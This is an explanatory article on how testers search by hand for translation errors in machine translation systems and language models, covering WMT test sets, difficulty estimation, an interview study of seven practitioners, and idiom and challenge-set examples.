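# How practitioners search by hand for the failures of translation systems and language models

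## Background: what it means to look for a system's failures by hand

People who build or evaluate language systems need to know where those systems go wrong, and the most direct way to find out is to use one and try to make it fail. A language system is any program that takes text and returns text, such as a translation service or a large language model (LLM). An LLM is trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text, and many people now also use LLMs for translation. A tester is anyone who searches for a system's failures in this way.

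To search for failures by hand, a tester chooses an input, runs the system on it and reads the output. The tester then either changes the input and runs it again or starts over with a different one. The inputs aren't written in advance, because the tester chooses each new one based on the previous output. This is the main difference from ordinary testing, where every system gets the same fixed inputs.

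### One turn of the loop

In machine translation, a program translates a text, called the source, from one language into another. Suppose a tester wants to know how an English-to-Czech system handles gender. The English word "nurse" fits a man or a woman, but the everyday Czech word, *sestra*, is feminine. The tester types a plain sentence about two new nurses who start work on Monday, and the translation contains *sestry*, the plural of *sestra*. The nurses in this sentence could be men or women, so this is hardly an error, but it suggests what to try next. The tester rewrites the source so that the feminine word would be wrong: "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The translation still contains *sestry*, which is now an error.

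That second sentence is a real test item from the Last Translation Benchmark, a collection of inputs that volunteers wrote to defeat leading translation systems (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026). Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated the nurses as *sestry*, and human raters gave all three translations 0 out of 100. A human translator chose *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers, and scored 100.

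A tester who has found one bad translation usually goes on to look for a failure mode, meaning a kind of error that the system makes repeatedly on inputs of a certain sort. This takes more rounds of testing. The tester might check whether the system still uses the feminine word for the nurses when the source calls one of them somebody's husband, and whether the same thing happens with secretaries. If it does, the tester has some grounds for thinking that the system misses indirect evidence about gender; otherwise, the problem is narrower than it first appeared.

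Errors also differ in severity. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, runs the field's best-known comparison of translation systems, and most of its human raters now use a scheme called Error Span Annotation. They mark each faulty stretch of a translation as minor if it leaves the core message intact, as a clumsy phrase might, or major if it changes or hides that message. They then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. The most severe errors are hallucinations, which in translation means output whose content is detached from the source, such as a fluent sentence about something the source never mentions.

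Reading translations takes time and a command of both languages, so evaluators often score them automatically. One method, quality estimation, uses only the source and the translation, with no correct translation to compare against. It is faster than reading, but automatic scores can mislead. Zouhar and colleagues reproduce one passage from WMT26 with four translations, three by machines and one by a person. Human scores ran from 70 to 100, and the highest automatic score, 86.0, went to the translation that people had scored at 70. One passage proves little about metrics in general, but it helps explain why testers still read the output themselves.

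### Why ordinary test sets became too easy

The standard alternative to typing inputs by hand is a test set, a fixed collection of source texts that every system translates and for which evaluators compute an average score. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a test set is only useful if it is hard enough. Developers learn very little about a system's weaknesses if it translates everything perfectly, and nobody can tell which of two systems is better if both come close to perfect. Researchers call a test set saturated when it is too easy in this way.

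The best systems had little room left to improve on WMT's 2024 test set, although its organisers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), wrote in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that machine translation was "not solved yet". *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the human scores and found that the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100, as did at least one system on nearly every individual source text. From English into Spanish, the top systems made almost no errors.

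The obvious remedy is harder text, but someone has to know which text is hard before any system has translated it. Proietti and colleagues made this a task, called translation difficulty estimation. They define difficulty relative to a particular system and target language. For a source *x*, a system *m* and a language *l*, the difficulty score *d* is the quality score that *m*'s translation of *x* into *l* receives. A lower score means a harder text, so if raters give one translation 60 and another 90, the first source was harder for that system in that language. An estimator has to predict *d* without access to the translation, whereas quality estimation scores a translation that already exists.

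To compare estimators, they checked how well each one ordered the sources from hard to easy:

$$\mathrm{DEC} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L}\frac{1}{|M_l|}\sum_{m \in M_l}\tau_b(\hat{D}_{m,l}, D_{m,l})$$

*D* is the list of actual scores for one system and language, and *D̂* is the list of predicted scores. τ_b is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two lists have the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated. The formula averages τ_b over the languages in *L* and the systems *M_l* that translate into each language *l*.

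The results are modest. The best score, 0.182, came from Sentinel-src-24, a model trained on human scores from earlier WMT years to predict translation quality from the source alone. Text length alone scored 0.121, and GPT-4o's ratings of each text's difficulty scored 0.080. Word rarity scored −0.040, which is no help.

For people who search by hand, the limit on how well difficulty can be predicted matters more than which predictor did best. The researchers calculated that even a perfect predictor that gave each source a single score, whatever the system or language, would have reached only 0.224. Much of a text's difficulty therefore varies with the system or language. When Proietti and colleagues compared four systems in pairs, the correlation between where one system did badly and where the other did was between 0.151 and 0.221. Between the systems and a human translator, it was between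 0.109 and 0.137. Noise in the ratings surely explains some of this. Even so, testers can't safely infer where a particular system fails from another system's failures, and still less from those of human translators, so they have to run the system and check its output.

### What harder test sets changed

The WMT organisers used difficulty estimation straight away. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how they scored candidate documents with a newer version of Sentinel-src, kept the hardest and then removed by hand any that were merely garbled. For the speech portion, they collected about 2,700 videos per language and ended up with between 59 and 86 clips.

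Scores fell, although most passages still had a near-perfect translation from some system. Even the best system for a language often averaged below 90. The best average ranged from 82.0 for English into Egyptian Arabic to 94.5 for English into Bhojpuri, excluding Maasai, where it was 11.5. It is hard to say how much of the drop came from the sampling. Literary texts, which the organisers had not sampled for difficulty, scored highest, as one would expect if the sampling worked. Speech scored lowest, but its sources were automatic transcripts containing errors, which would make any text harder to translate.

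Lower scores do not necessarily separate the best systems, either. In English to Italian, four systems finished between 78.7 and 79.4, with no statistically significant difference between them. *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Chinese and English, shows the same thing more clearly. It started from 108,554 sentence pairs and kept the 10,000 that scored highest for difficulty, specialist knowledge and terminology, spread evenly over 12 subject areas. It then compared 22 systems on these pairs and on FLORES-200, a widely used general test set, with an LLM as the judge. From Chinese into English, the gap between the best and the worst system was 7.87 points on FLORES-200 and 15.74 on the harder set, which makes the harder set much better for telling weak systems from strong ones. Almost all of the extra spread is below the top of the table, since the nine best systems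 lie within 1.07 points of one another on FLORES-200 and the nine best on the harder set lie within 1.16.

WMT26, held in October 2026, was harder again. The best evidence comes from *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), for which people annotated the same system's output on the 2024 and 2026 test sets. Across nine target languages, the share of passages with at least one major error rose from 15.8% to 24.0%.

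The share rose unevenly across languages. It more than doubled for Mexican Spanish, from 14.2% to 34.9%, but hardly changed for Italian and fell for Korean, from 29.9% to 19.3%. The two rounds took place in different months with somewhat different annotators, so the figures for single languages are less reliable than the overall rise. Kocmi and colleagues describe WMT24 as nearly solved for widely used languages, which seems generous given that a strong system still made a major error in about one passage in six.

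For 2026, WMT (2026) also planned to have people evaluate every submitted system, apart from obviously bad outliers. In 2025, the organisers had used automatic scores to decide which systems people would evaluate. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on those scores in all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human raters.

### Selecting, writing and searching

Hand search is one of three ways to obtain hard inputs. Evaluators can also select them from existing text, as the WMT25 organisers did, or write them from a fixed list of known difficulties to make a challenge set, also called a test suite. Selection takes little effort and yields real text, but it can only return what is already in the pool, and Zouhar, Xu and colleagues argue that too few hard examples occur naturally. Automatic difficulty estimators also tend to favour long texts. In tests by Proietti and colleagues,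 the correlation between Sentinel-src's difficulty ranking and source length was 0.66. Writing from a list gives evaluators much more control. Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) lists test suites on Korean game text, on gender and occupation in Turkish, and on sentence structures that differ between English and Icelandic. But somebody must already suspect a difficulty before it can go on the list. A tester working by hand can follow up a surprise, and the seven practitioners whom Zouhar, Xu and colleagues interviewed worked in roughly this way. The results depend on who is searching, because testers with different languages and different amounts of patience will find different things.

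### Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

To find a failure, an evaluator needs only one good example of an input on which the system goes wrong. Measuring the failure means estimating how often it happens across a stated body of text, which requires a sample chosen without regard to how the system performs on it.

Evaluating a system on randomly chosen sentences is a very different job from searching for its failures. Suppose a system makes a certain serious error on one in every thousand sentences that its users send. An evaluator who reads the translations of 1,000 of those sentences, chosen at random, has a 37% chance of never seeing the error (0.999 to the power of 1,000). To see it ten times, the evaluator would have to read about 10,000. A tester who has guessed the cause might produce ten cases in an afternoon.

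Suppose a tester types 40 sentences into a system and ten of them trigger the same error. This 25% rate doesn't estimate how often the system fails in ordinary use, because the tester picked sentences that seemed likely to fail and used the earlier results to choose the later ones. The same result could come from a system that makes the error once in a thousand ordinary sentences or once in a million. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues accept this limit for the Last Translation Benchmark, which is meant to expose specific weaknesses, not to estimate the quality that a typical user gets.

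By contrast, a rare but serious flaw can get "hidden in the average", as WMT (2025) put it when inviting researchers to submit test suites. A system may well score above 90 on a general test set and still refer to two male sprinters as *sestry* ("sisters"). The lower scores from WMT25 also don't give the error rate on everyday text, because the organisers kept the news, speech and social media documents that looked hardest.

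## The interview study of seven translation practitioners

Zouhar, Xu and colleagues wanted their program MT-breaker to search for hard-to-translate texts the way a human expert does, so before settling its design they asked seven translation practitioners how they search by hand. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, published in 2025 and again in March 2026 in the proceedings of a workshop on multilingual evaluation, includes a short account of the interviews. The abstract, which is the same in both versions, mentions human experts only as the inspiration for the program.

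### The participants, the task and the questions

All seven participants had at least two years of experience developing or evaluating translation models, in universities or industry. Zouhar and colleagues call them I1 to I7 and give no other details, such as whether they also translate, which languages they speak, where they work or how the researchers recruited them.

Each interview had two stages. First, the participant tried to find weaknesses in a translation model, commenting aloud on their decisions and actions along the way. The researchers don't name the model or the languages. Then they asked five questions, which in paraphrase were:

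1. What do you type first when you are looking for a model's weak points?
2. What sort of language do you use in your inputs?
3. Do you have particular errors in mind when you choose an input?
4. Do your later inputs grow out of the first one?
5. How do you know when to drop a direction and try another?

A direction here is one idea about where the system is weak, which the tester explores through a series of related inputs. The questions follow the search loop closely, but some are leading. Almost any two inputs are related in some way, so it is easy to answer yes to the fourth question, and the fifth assumes that testers work in directions.

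Most participants began with text they expected to be hard. After finding a minor error, six of the seven tended to change the same input to provoke a bigger one. Six also tried malformed text, such as one word repeated many times, or text in mixed or wrong languages. When a line of testing produced no errors, some gave up after one or two inputs and others after ten.

The researchers did not record the interviews, so their findings must rest on notes or memory, and nobody else can check them against a transcript. They also report the two stages together, so when they write that six practitioners modify an input after a minor error, it is unclear whether they watched this happen or the practitioners told them so. The figures for giving up look like answers to the fifth question, since 5 and 10 are the sort of round numbers people give when asked. Such answers may be inaccurate, because a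 tester who believes they try ten variations before moving on may in practice stop after four.

### What thinking aloud captures and misses

The first stage used a think-aloud protocol, in which people say what they are thinking while they do a task. This suits the subject because a log of the inputs would record what a tester changed but not why. In the earlier example of the two nurses, a log would contain a sentence about starting work on Monday and then one about the men's 100m record. Only the tester could explain that the second sentence was meant to rule out women.

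People can also describe their thinking afterwards, but those descriptions are generally less reliable because people may add, drop or alter steps when they rely on memory. For this reason, *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations* (2026), a comparison of experts and novices, had its participants talk as they worked. The five questions are therefore the less reliable half of the interviews. They are about a practitioner's general habits, so practitioners have to generalize from years of remembered sessions to answer them honestly.

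Having people talk during the task also misses some of their thinking. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of how physicians reach a diagnosis, points out that people can only put into words the thoughts they notice, so anything automatic goes unreported. This is a problem for a study of experts, who do a great deal automatically. Zouhar and colleagues found that the practitioners relied on intuition about which part of an input had caused an error. That is probably true, but "intuition" may simply be the word for the part of the search that the practitioners could not describe. Someone who wanted to teach or program the skill would most want to know what happens in that part.

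Talking might also change the search itself. Psychologists call a measurement reactive if it changes the thing it measures. In 1980, Ericsson and Simon proposed that people can voice their thoughts during a task without becoming more or less accurate at it. They expected accuracy to change when a researcher asks for explanations, because people then have to come up with reasons that the task doesn't require. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, tested the prediction with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments.

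The prediction held up well. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, report that across 94 studies plain thinking aloud did not change performance, while having to explain one's thoughts improved it. One exception was an experiment in which older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points on a test of abstract reasoning, without being asked to explain anything. Younger adults showed no such gain, and thinking aloud made no difference on the other tasks, which included mental multiplication. The experimenters guessed that talking helped the older adults ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this.

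It is unclear whether the seven practitioners voiced their thoughts as they worked or justified each move to an interviewer, since Zouhar and colleagues say only that they were "commenting on their decisions and actions". The paper cites a handbook on designing user interfaces for this method, not the psychological work on verbal reports. If the practitioners were justifying their moves, the meta-analysis suggests that they may have searched somewhat better than they do alone. They may also have preferred inputs that are easy to justify, such as idioms, to inputs based on a hunch, such as one about a comma.

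The 94 studies can't settle this, because they mostly measure performance. The interviews were about how testers search, and talking could change that without changing how many errors they find. Talking also takes extra time, so a practitioner who narrates each input may try fewer per hour and, as a result, might abandon a direction sooner than usual.

The study of physicians raises the possibility that having a researcher listen, even by telephone, pushes people towards answers that make them look good. The translation practitioners were showing their skills to researchers in their own field, so they seem to have had a good reason to try something clever.

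Researchers can reduce some of these problems by letting participants practise first and by prompting them when they fall silent. *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students’ Think-Aloud Protocols* treats both as requirements for a rigorous study. A long silence can mean that the person is struggling or that they are doing something so familiar that it needs no thought. Zouhar and colleagues mention neither practice sessions nor prompts, and without recordings, researchers cannot examine the silences afterwards.

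### What seven people can show

Suppose for the moment that the seven were a random sample of machine translation practitioners. If a share *p* of all practitioners use some technique, the chance that none of the seven uses it is

$$(1-p)^7$$

If 20% of practitioners use a technique, the chance that none of the seven participants uses it is 0.8 to the power of 7, or about 21%. In that case the study would have missed the technique even if every participant had reported everything they do. The chance is 48% for a technique that 10% use and below 1% for one that 50% use, so a widespread technique would almost certainly have turned up.

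The same sample says much less about how widespread a habit is. Six of seven is 86%, and it's tempting to conclude that a large majority of practitioners modify an input after a minor error. A 95% exact interval shows how far the true share could be from 86%. Its lower end is the share at which six or more out of seven would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$7p^6(1-p) + p^7 = 0.025$$

The solution is *p* = 0.42. The upper end is the share at which six or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − *p*⁷ = 0.025, which gives *p* = 0.996. The true share could therefore be anything from a minority of 42% to practically everyone. Other counts from the interviews also leave a wide range of possible shares:

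| What participants did | Number out of seven | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| Took text from the internet and edited it | 7 | 59% to 100% |
| Modified an input after a minor error | 6 | 42% to 99.6% |
| Typed random characters | 2 | 4% to 71% |
| Any technique that nobody used or mentioned | 0 | 0% to 41% |

The last row shows that as many as two in five practitioners might use a technique that does not appear in the study.

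Even these figures are too favorable to the study, because they account only for chance error in random sampling. The formulas assume that every practitioner was equally likely to take part and that each was chosen independently. Interviewers seldom come close to this, because they ask people they can reach, who tend to know one another and to have learned the job in the same places.

Suppose the seven practitioners came from two teams, and everyone on a team searches in the same way. The study would then have sampled two sets of habits instead of seven. Its chance of missing a technique that 20% of teams use would be 0.8 squared, or 64%, three times the earlier figure. Interviewing five more people from the same two teams wouldn't lower that chance. Nothing suggests that the real sample was this lopsided, but without any information about recruitment, readers can't work out how far it was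 from random, or in which direction. For instance, people who agree to hunt for errors in front of an interviewer might enjoy it more than most and so keep going for longer.

### From what testers do to whether it works

Researchers normally code interviews, a slow process of sorting each remark or action into categories under written rules. Often two people do this separately and then compare their results. Zouhar and colleagues report no coding procedure, which makes gaps in their data hard to interpret. For example, they give figures for how long six of the participants persist with an unproductive direction, but none for I7. Perhaps I7 had no fixed habit, gave an answer that was hard to summarise, or was never asked. Every count in the study is uncertain for the same reason, since a label missing from a list could mean that the person doesn't use the technique or only that nobody recorded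 it. The researchers also don't explain what they counted as a minor error, and the finding about six of the seven participants depends on that definition.

The purpose of the interviews may also have affected the findings. Zouhar and colleagues were designing a program that repeatedly modifies a text, and they report that practitioners do the same. They may well have designed the program that way because of what they heard, but people who are building a tool naturally pay most attention to behaviour that the tool could copy. The findings on malformed input are more convincing in this respect. The researchers told their program to make only grammatical edits, so they had nothing to gain from reporting that practitioners type ungrammatical sentences and random characters.

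The study's largest gap is that it did not measure success. Zouhar and colleagues don't report how many errors each practitioner found, how serious the errors were or how long the search took, so we can't tell whether I2, who persists for about ten inputs, finds more than I1, who stops after one or two. Modifying an input after a minor error might be the best use of a tester's time, or it might produce ten versions of one failure while others go unnoticed. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning testers to persist or move on, then counting the distinct failures each group finds in an hour. Experience is a poor substitute for this experiment. After two years in the job, people will know which inputs break a translation system, because they see the result each time, but they won't know what they would have found by searching differently.

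A defender of the study could reply that much of this criticism, and nearly all of the arithmetic, holds it to the wrong standard, because identifying what practitioners do doesn't require counting how many of them do it. Two practitioners who type random characters are enough to show that some practitioners do so, however the researchers recruited them and however wide the interval around two in seven is. A designer who needs ideas for a program, or a newcomer who needs ideas for a test, can use a list of techniques without knowing how common each one is.

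This reply successfully defends most of what is interesting in the interviews, but not the claim that iterative, targeted search is "a common strategy", which is about how many people do it. The interviews also probably missed some techniques. Only one participant started with archaic expressions and only one with song lyrics, so an eighth might well have started with something else. Interviewers who want a fuller list often continue until new participants stop adding to it. With a random sample, interviewing 14 practitioners instead of seven would have cut the chance of missing a technique that one in five practitioners use from 21% to about 4%.

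## The first input: starting from text known to be hard

Most of the seven practitioners began with a known hard input, a kind of text they already expected systems to get wrong. Zouhar and colleagues report that I1, I5 and I7 opened with idioms and colloquialisms, I4 with archaic expressions and I3 with song lyrics. They list no opening input for I2 or I6, but elsewhere they mention practitioners who start with random inputs, and these two may be among them.

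Testers have good reason to start with an input known to be hard. A good system will translate an ordinary sentence correctly, which doesn't help the tester decide what to type next. An idiom is more likely to produce at least a small error that the tester can investigate.

### Editing text from the internet

All seven practitioners at some point took text from the internet and edited it by hand. Zouhar and colleagues don't record why, but copying a paragraph from a forum takes seconds. Somebody wrote it for a purpose other than testing, so a bad translation of it is a failure that real users could encounter. A few searches will also turn up more subjects and styles than most people could invent.

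There is some evidence that invented text lacks variety, although it comes from an LLM rather than human testers. Zouhar and colleagues asked an LLM to write hard-to-translate English texts from scratch, kept the hardest of every ten attempts and compared them with texts from WMT24. The LLM's texts included the quick brown fox sentence and, more than once, "It is what it is." They covered 131 topics, against 247 for the WMT24 texts. A model rated their naturalness at 54 out of 100 on average, against 93 for the WMT24 texts. Human testers are surely more inventive, though probably less so as they write more sentences.

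Models train on so much text from the internet that a famous line may already be in a system's training data, alongside a human translation. Juliet's "Wherefore art thou Romeo?" is therefore a poor test of archaic English, because a system can reproduce a published translation without interpreting "wherefore" as "why". The tester can fix this by changing the line to "Wherefore art thou late?", so that the system has no published translation to copy.

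### What makes these inputs hard

An idiom is a fixed phrase whose meaning doesn't follow from its words. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, give the example "He got cold feet right before the wedding." A word-for-word Spanish translation is *Él tuvo pies fríos justo antes de la boda*, which means his feet were cold. Their idiomatic version, *Él se echó atrás justo antes de la boda*, means he backed out.

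To translate this correctly, a system has to treat "cold feet" as a unit and recognize that it is figurative here, though it would be literal in a story about a man walking through snow. The system then has to find a Spanish expression with the same meaning, which contains neither "cold" nor "feet". If it goes wrong, the result is still a grammatical Spanish sentence, so someone who reads only the Spanish may never suspect that the wedding was in doubt.

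Automatic scorers often miss the problem too. Marmonier and colleagues collected 163 English sentences with idioms, each paired with a literal and an idiomatic translation into one of nine languages, and scored the translations with 21 quality estimation systems. They divided each system's average score for the literal translations by its average for the idiomatic ones, so a ratio above 1 means the system rated the wrong versions higher on average. For Italian, the widely used CometKiwi model from 2022 had a ratio of 1.42. Only three of the 21 systems consistently rated the idiomatic translations higher in all nine languages. A tester who starts with an idiom and checks the score instead of the translation may mistake a bad translation for a good one.

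Colloquialisms cause similar trouble, made worse because they change quickly and vary between regions and trades. One appears in the WMT26 passage whose worst translation received the highest automatic score. The passage begins "He was enthusiastic today and travelling beautifully", apparently about a racehorse. Google Translate chose *cestoval*, the Czech verb for going on a journey, while the human translator wrote *cválal*, "galloped". Given Marmonier and colleagues' results, the high score for Google Translate's version is to be expected.

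Archaic expressions are rare in modern text, so a model has fewer examples to learn from, and some old words have changed their meaning. The translator must also decide whether the result should sound old. Lyrics have conflicting requirements, since a translation that keeps the rhyme may have to give up the literal meaning. They are useful for getting strange output, but it is hard to prove that the output is wrong, because two competent translators could produce very different versions of the same verse.

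The evidence on both is thin. In *CoST of breaking the LLMs*, Mukherjee, Yadav and Shrivastava (2024) tested how well 16 systems translated 1,947 English sentences into Hindi. They used length, grammatical depth and similar criteria to choose sentences ranging from simple to complex. They concluded that every system struggled with poetry, conversation and the archaic style of legal writing. But their poetry category has only 18 sentences, and the comparison between categories rests on automatic scores. Most of those scores measure how close the output is to a single human translation, so they can penalize a good translation of a poem for being worded differently.

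### Where testers learn what is hard

The practitioners drew on what Zouhar and colleagues call prior knowledge of typical failure points. Some of this knowledge must come from experience, but much of it has been in print for decades. Marmonier and colleagues trace the argument that idioms make machine translation impossible to a 1952 paper by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. More recent guidelines for academics who use translation systems advise them to remove idioms from their text before translating it.

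Researchers also turned this knowledge into challenge sets. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, trace the first to King and Falkedal in 1990. In 2017, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster made an influential one by writing English sentences whose most natural French translations have a different structure.

Isabelle and Kuhn then had to start again for the opposite direction, in *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation*, because the difficulties are different. A system translating "know" into French has to choose between *savoir* and *connaître*, but both verbs become "know" in English. Isabelle and Kuhn used their own experience and a detailed comparative grammar of the two languages to write 506 short French sentences in everyday vocabulary, each about one difficulty. Each sentence has a yes-or-no question,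 and evaluators ignore any error that the question doesn't cover. One sentence containing an idiom is *Ils partiront entre chien et loup*, which is literally "They will leave between dog and wolf" and means that they will leave at dusk.

Isabelle and Kuhn tested Google Translate and DeepL on the set in October 2017 and again in January 2018. In October, Google translated 16 of the 49 idioms correctly and DeepL 29. Both systems did much worse on idioms than on the whole set, where their success rates were 63.6% and 76.5%, so an idiom was a good first input for a tester looking for failures in 2017.

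### Two test suites from WMT

WMT (2024) gave its test suites the theme "Help us break LLMs" and asked for tests that would reveal serious flaws within generally good output. Contributors could try a preliminary version on existing systems in the spring. They had to submit their final source texts in June and received the translations in July, so they couldn't write new inputs in response to the competing systems' output, the way a tester working by hand can. For 2026, WMT explicitly allowed contributors to use LLMs to write and score their suites.

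In *Killing Two Flies with One Stone*, Ármannsson, Hafsteinsson and colleagues (2024) submitted a test suite on translating English idioms and proper names into Icelandic. They began with a published list of 591 English expressions and dropped those they considered obscure, those with a direct Icelandic equivalent and those they could not find in a large collection of news text. This left 199, to which they added "kill two birds with one stone". For each of the 200 idioms, they took two sentences from the news and, where possible, added a sentence that uses the same words literally, such as "Are you supposed to chew the fat from steak?"

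People checked a sample of the translations and found that Claude 3.5 did best, with 75% of the idioms and 86% of the literal sentences correct. Several systems did well only on the literal sentences. One anonymous commercial system, ONLINE-B, got 90% of those right but only 23% of the idioms, which suggests that it translated more or less word by word whatever the context.

Names were also hard, although none of the seven practitioners started with them. In Icelandic, the person who dreams goes in the accusative case, so "Helga dreams of flying" needs the form *Helgu*. If a system leaves the name unchanged, the sentence is about a man called Helgi, because *Helga* is the accusative of his name. Every system got fewer than half of the place names right. Ármannsson and colleagues admit that their automatic scoring of names was crude and rejected some acceptable translations.

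*Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a much broader suite, built for WMT25, with 465 items in 13 categories, from false friends to verb tense. Linguists wrote the items or picked them from existing text. A good item forces the translator to rebuild the sentence in Russian but makes sense without further context, as in "The skiers skied the trail clean of snow." Hand-written rules accepted or rejected the expected translations, and three annotators judged the rest, about 45% of the output. Each annotator judged a different part, so their rate of disagreement is unknown.

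The ten strong systems in their comparison passed 89.9% of the items on average. They did worst on multi-word expressions, the category that includes idioms, where they passed 80.4%. One system translated "Enjoy your meal" with a verb form that Russians never use in that sense, and added a note wrongly describing the phrase as a common colloquialism. Many systems translated "sponsor the legislation" with the Russian word *sponsor*, which rarely means someone who introduces a bill.

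Even strong systems in 2025 failed on multi-word expressions about one time in five, roughly twice their failure rate on the test suite as a whole. The number of failures these items expose depends heavily on the system. Yandex passed 92.7% of them and UvA-MT 67.3%.

### CheckList: choosing starting points from a grid

Testers who rely on memory think of idioms first and may never test negation or dates. In 2020, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Beyond Accuracy*, a method called CheckList in which the tester fills in a grid. Each row is an ability a system should have, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and each column is a type of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one person's name for another. A directional test makes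 a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding a complaint to a review should not make a system rate it as more positive.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues also measured whether the grid helps. They gave 18 people with experience of language technology two hours to test a model that predicts whether two questions mean the same thing. Six people worked unaided, six received a list of abilities to test, and six received the list and software for generating many test sentences from a template.

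| Condition | Tests written per person | Bugs found per person |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain in bugs came from the list alone. People who knew how to test a model evidently did not think of everything worth testing, and a page of suggestions more than doubled the number of bugs they found. However, the groups were small, and the participants rated the severity of their own bugs. The model was also a version of BERT, which is very weak by today's standards, so almost any new idea might have exposed a fault. There is little reason to expect the same numbers from testing a current LLM with a list of translation difficulties.

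### Do known difficulties lead only to known failures?

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, object that challenge sets assume "the relevant sources of translation difficulty are already known". They collected whatever examples contributors could find and worked out categories of difficulty afterwards. The same objection applies to a tester who always starts with an idiom. If the system fails, the tester has confirmed that idioms are hard, which people have known since 1952. Whole areas of weakness may be on nobody's list, which is one reason to start with something else, such as a task from the tester's own work.

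Lists also go out of date. Google's score on Isabelle and Kuhn's idioms rose from 16 to 24 out of 49 in three months, although DeepL's slipped from 29 to 28. The Russian suite shows larger changes. Manakhimova, Macketanz and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Linguistic Performance of Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, reported the results for an earlier version, which can be set beside those for 2025:

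| Category, English to Russian | Average pass rate, 2024 | Average pass rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 69.2% | 97.0% |
| Multi-word expressions | 69.5% | 80.4% |
| False friends | 70.7% | 92.5% |
| Function words | 89.1% | 93.8% |
| Subordinate clauses | 89.7% | 94.3% |

The two years are not strictly comparable. The 2024 averages cover 18 systems, including some very poor ones, while the 2025 averages cover only ten strong ones. The linguists also removed some items and made the rules stricter. But these changes can't easily explain why the order of the categories changed. Ambiguous words went from the hardest category to the easiest, though the 2025 figure is based on only ten items. A tester who learned in 2024 to start with ambiguous words and still did so in 2025 would have wasted many inputs.

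Translation of multi-word expressions improved too, but they went from one of the hardest categories to the hardest. Some old difficulties evidently last. Moghe and colleagues cite challenge sets on gender bias from as early as 2017, and in 2026 three leading systems still called two male sprinters *sestry* ("sisters").

Text known to be hard can also lead testers to new kinds of failure. Ármannsson and colleagues noticed that a prominent online service translated "kill two birds with one stone" correctly, using the Icelandic idiom about hitting two *flies* with one blow. They kept testing with "He killed two birds yesterday", and the service changed the birds to flies. Four of the 17 systems in their study made the same mistake. They treated a literal sentence as an idiom, the reverse of the familiar worry that systems would take idioms literally.

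An outdated list of difficult text harms a manual search much less than it harms a test set, where items that every system passes stay until someone removes them. A tester who types an idiom and gets a good translation has lost perhaps a minute and can change the sentence or try something else.

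## Changing the input after a small error, and when to give up

A first input often produces only a minor error. When this happened, six of the seven practitioners whom Zouhar and colleagues interviewed (I1 to I6) tended to keep the input and change the part they suspected until the system made a bigger mistake.

It makes sense to keep varying an input that has produced a small error, because the error is evidence that something nearby is wrong. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious weakness with clock times, and that a small error is three times as likely if the weakness exists. Seeing one raises the chance to 75%. These numbers are made up, but few untested ideas will look as promising as one that has already produced an error.

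### From a small error to a large one

Zouhar and colleagues don't break the practice down further, but it must involve roughly four steps. The tester guesses which part of the input caused the error, changes only that part, compares the new translation with the old one, and then makes further changes to whichever input gave the worse translation.

Here is an illustration with made-up translations. In British English, "half seven" means 7:30. The German phrase that looks the same, *halb sieben*, means 6:30, because Germans count the half hour towards the next hour. A tester is trying out an English-to-German system:

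| Input | Time in the translation | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| We ate around half seven and then watched a film. | *halb sieben* (6:30), wrong | The time is off by an hour |
| We ate at half seven and then watched a film. | *halb sieben* (6:30), wrong | "Around" is not the cause |
| We ate around half past seven and then watched a film. | *halb acht* (7:30), right | The missing "past" matters |
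| We ate around half ten and then watched a film. | *halb zehn* (9:30), wrong | Other hours go wrong too |
| Give her the insulin at half seven. | *halb sieben* (6:30), wrong | The same fault can be dangerous |

The error is minor at first because nothing in the story depends on when they ate. The tester guesses that "around" confused the system, but that guess is wrong, so the tester goes back to the original sentence and tries another part. Adding "past" fixes the translation. That sentence is the most informative of the five because it shows where the failure stops, but a tester who only built on the worse result would discard it.

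The insulin sentence changes several things at once. This is fine here because the tester already has a good idea of the cause and only wants to know how serious the consequences can be. If the system had translated the sentence correctly, the tester would not have known whether the medical subject, the command or the shorter length had made the difference.

### Isolating a cause and adding difficulty

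Suppose the tester had followed the first sentence with "We had our tea round about half seven, give or take, then stuck a film on." This harder sentence would probably produce more translation errors and a lower score. But the tester would have less idea of what was wrong with the system, because "tea" (here an evening meal), "give or take" and "stuck a film on" could each have caused some of the errors.

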